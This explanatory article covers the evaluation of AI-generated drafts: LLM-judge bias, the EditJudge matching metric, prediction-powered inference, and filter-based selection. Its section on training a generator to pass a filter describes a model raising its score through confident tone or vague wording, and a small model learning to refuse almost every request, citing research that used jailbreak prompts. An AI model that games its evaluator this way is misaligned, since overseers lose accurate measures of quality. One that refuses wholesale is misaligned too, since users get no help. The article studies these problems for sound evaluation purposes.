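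*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with biology questions from a standard exam benchmark. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
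|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Tuned PPI correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its interval still excluded the true value.

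Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. That would have revealed the problem in biology, but not in mathematics. There, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shop should therefore label a new sample when it replaces its generator, even if the classifier seems to work as well as before.

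### EditJudge

Another automatic measure compares drafts with what a person wrote. EditJudge, the sentence-matching method from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimates what a clinician would add to and delete from a draft. For each sentence of the clinician's reply, a language model copies out any part of the draft that the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite, or answers "NO MATCH". For example, the clinician's question "Have you eaten anything out of the ordinary for you?" matched a draft's question about recent changes in diet. But a clinician's offer of help with "any issues with getting the medication" did not match a draft's general invitation to raise questions or concerns, because the offer was more specific.

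Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences, and the draft covers two of them and contains eight other sentences. Precision is 2/10, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.27. The clinician would write five sentences without the draft, but writes three and deletes eight with it, which is more work if a deletion takes as much effort as an addition. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* assumes equal effort, so its interpretation of such a score as a 27% reduction in editing is doubtful.

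The researchers trained the matching model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on 450 examples and tested it on 50. Three of them labelled the examples and consulted two clinicians about the difficult ones. The model's output matched these labels 96% of the time.

A model that always answered "NO MATCH" would have scored 72% on the same test, since the published results imply that 36 of the 50 examples had no match. Only the other 14 tested whether the matching model could find matching text. The researchers also compared ten versions of the matching model on these 50 examples and kept the best, which tends to inflate the result. All the test drafts came from one small medical model, but the study then used EditJudge on drafts by much larger models. Fiedler's results suggest that EditJudge's error rate could be different on those drafts.

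The table shows scores on 100 partly synthetic patient messages. Themes are broad categories of content, such as empathy, symptom questions and logistics. Two of the models received a plain prompt, while Gemini's prompt described the themes. The last row gives the scores when one clinician's reply was used as another's draft.

| Source of draft | Content precision | Content recall | Content F1 | Theme F1 |
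|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The best AI drafts and the other clinicians' replies had almost the same F1. Gemini covered more of what the clinician wanted to say than the other clinicians did, but it also included more that the clinician didn't want to say. On real patient messages, the study tested only small models that the hospital could run itself, and the best average F1 was about 0.15.

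A draft can score poorly and still be usable. When one patient asked for stronger allergy medicine, one clinician offered sympathy and asked what the patient had already tried, while another asked six questions and told the patient to book an appointment. Either reply might be acceptable to send, but each would score poorly if judged against the other. Because EditJudge measures similarity to a particular clinician's reply, its scores are useful for comparing models but can't be converted into the share of drafts that are usable. The study also has no data on clinicians editing drafts, so how well the estimated edits match real ones is unknown.

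EditJudge can't work as a live filter either. It needs the clinician's reply, and once that exists nobody needs the draft.

### Scoring without a reference

In machine translation, a quality-estimation model reads the original text and the translation and predicts the score a person would give the translation, or how much of it an editor would have to change. The model needs no reference translation, so a translation company can use it to decide which translations to send straight to the customer and which to give to an editor. An acceptability classifier does much the same job for other kinds of text, with a yes/no standard.

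Predicted scores contain errors, and Gao and colleagues argue that developers should use automatic metrics to reduce human annotation, not replace it. They applied PPI to six datasets of machine translations and proposed ranking metrics by the share of human labels each would save. In a comparison of two translation systems, this share depends on how well the difference between the metric's scores for the systems' translations of a sentence tracks the difference between the human scores.

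A metric can correlate well with human scores overall and still save few labels in such a comparison. Suppose drafts about warranties are usually bad and drafts about opening hours are usually good, and the shop's classifier gives low scores to all the former and high scores to all the latter. Its scores would match the reviewers' verdicts fairly well, but they would not help determine whether a new generator writes better warranty replies than the old one.

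Even a metric that tends to give worse translations higher scores can reduce the number of human labels needed, because PPI can give it a negative weight. The reduction depends on how strongly the metric correlates with the human labels, whether positively or negatively.

### Why a filter can't grade its own output

If the shop runs its classifier on the drafts that agents received, 100% will pass, because the filter has already removed the ones that fail. But only 91.3% of the drafts delivered by the lenient filter are acceptable. The classifier wrongly passed the rest, so running it again won't reveal them.

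The average score of the delivered drafts is more informative than their pass rate, but it equals delivered precision only if the scores are calibrated for those drafts. The shop needs human labels to check that. PPI can't reduce the number of labels needed if it uses only the pass/block verdicts, since every delivered draft has the same verdict. It can still reduce that number somewhat if it uses the scores and they separate good delivered drafts from bad ones.

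Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts makes the scores even less reliable as a measure of quality. Suppose eight drafts each have a 70% chance of being acceptable, and the classifier's scores vary randomly around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores will average about 0.84, although the chosen draft is no more likely to be acceptable than the others. Developers who report that average will overstate quality, because this method favors drafts that the classifier scored too high.

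A second classifier can provide a partial check, but it will probably make many of the same mistakes if it was trained on the same labels. SQuARe avoided circular evaluation by having people judge the answers its classifier had chosen.

### Training the generator to pass

The problem gets worse if the shop trains its generator to pass the filter. The generator could learn to write better replies, but it could also learn other ways to raise the score, such as using a confident tone or vague wording about dates. Suppose the training doesn't improve any drafts but raises the share of bad ones that pass from 20% to 60%. The pass rate would rise from 69% to 81%, while delivered precision would fall from 91% to 78%. The correction formula with the old error rates would estimate the true share at 87%, although it is still 70%.

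*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that training a generator to avoid being blocked tends to produce borderline outputs that are just safe enough to pass. A filter makes most of its mistakes on these outputs. The paper's alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the generator for outputs that the filter can confidently classify as either safe or unsafe.

Borderline outputs are a problem because, under the shop's cost rule, the expected loss from a mistake is highest exactly at the threshold. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 0.9. Counting a false block as a loss of 1, a draft with a 90% chance of being acceptable has an expected loss of 0.9 whether the shop passes or blocks it. The expected loss is only 0.09 for passing a draft with a 99% chance, and 0.1 for blocking one with a 10% chance. Ball and Haupt prove a general version of this,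 assuming that as an output's harm score rises, the value of passing it never increases and the value of blocking it never decreases.

They turned this into a reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

Here t is the filter's estimated probability that the output is unsafe, and a separate reward model scores usefulness. The second term is 0 at the threshold and 0.5 at the filter's maximum confidence.

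Ball and Haupt trained four small models from 2024 on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and the rest were ordinary instructions and harmful questions. They used Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then graded what a user would receive for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harm (0 to 3). Blocked outputs received the lowest score on both scales. The table gives average helpfulness, then average harm.

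| Model | Before training | Usefulness reward only | Boundary reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

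With both rewards, harm fell for all four models, and helpfulness either rose or didn't change significantly. But the usefulness reward alone did about as well for the 7B and 14B models, so the boundary reward was clearly valuable only for Gemma. None of the experiments trained a generator only to pass the filter, so they don't test the claim that such training produces borderline outputs.

Training a model only to raise a filter's score can make it unhelpful. The smallest model, trained on the boundary reward alone, learned to refuse almost every request. The filter could confidently classify a refusal as safe, but users got no help. A customer service generator might similarly learn to answer everything with "Thank you for your message, we will look into it".

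Weaker filters also made the 7B model less helpful. With ShieldGemma, which has 2 billion parameters, average helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Another experiment rewarded the model for writing clearly unsafe replies to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them. Harm rose for three of the four models because the filter missed some of these replies.

The results also depend on the grader. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models trained on the boundary reward alone, only the largest became both more helpful and less harmful. The other three became less helpful. Ball and Haupt trained each model only once per setting and limited outputs to 96 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. They also warn that the method could increase outputs on which the filter is confident but wrong.

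Boundary Guidance is better suited to safety filters than to the shop's filter. If someone asks for help with a crime, a clearly unsafe output does little damage because the filter blocks it. A customer asking about headphones needs an answer, so a clearly bad draft is no better for them than a borderline one that the filter blocks. The shop would have to reward only clearly acceptable drafts, which means training the generator to raise the classifier's score. It would then need people who had no part in labelling the training data to judge whether the drafts had improved.
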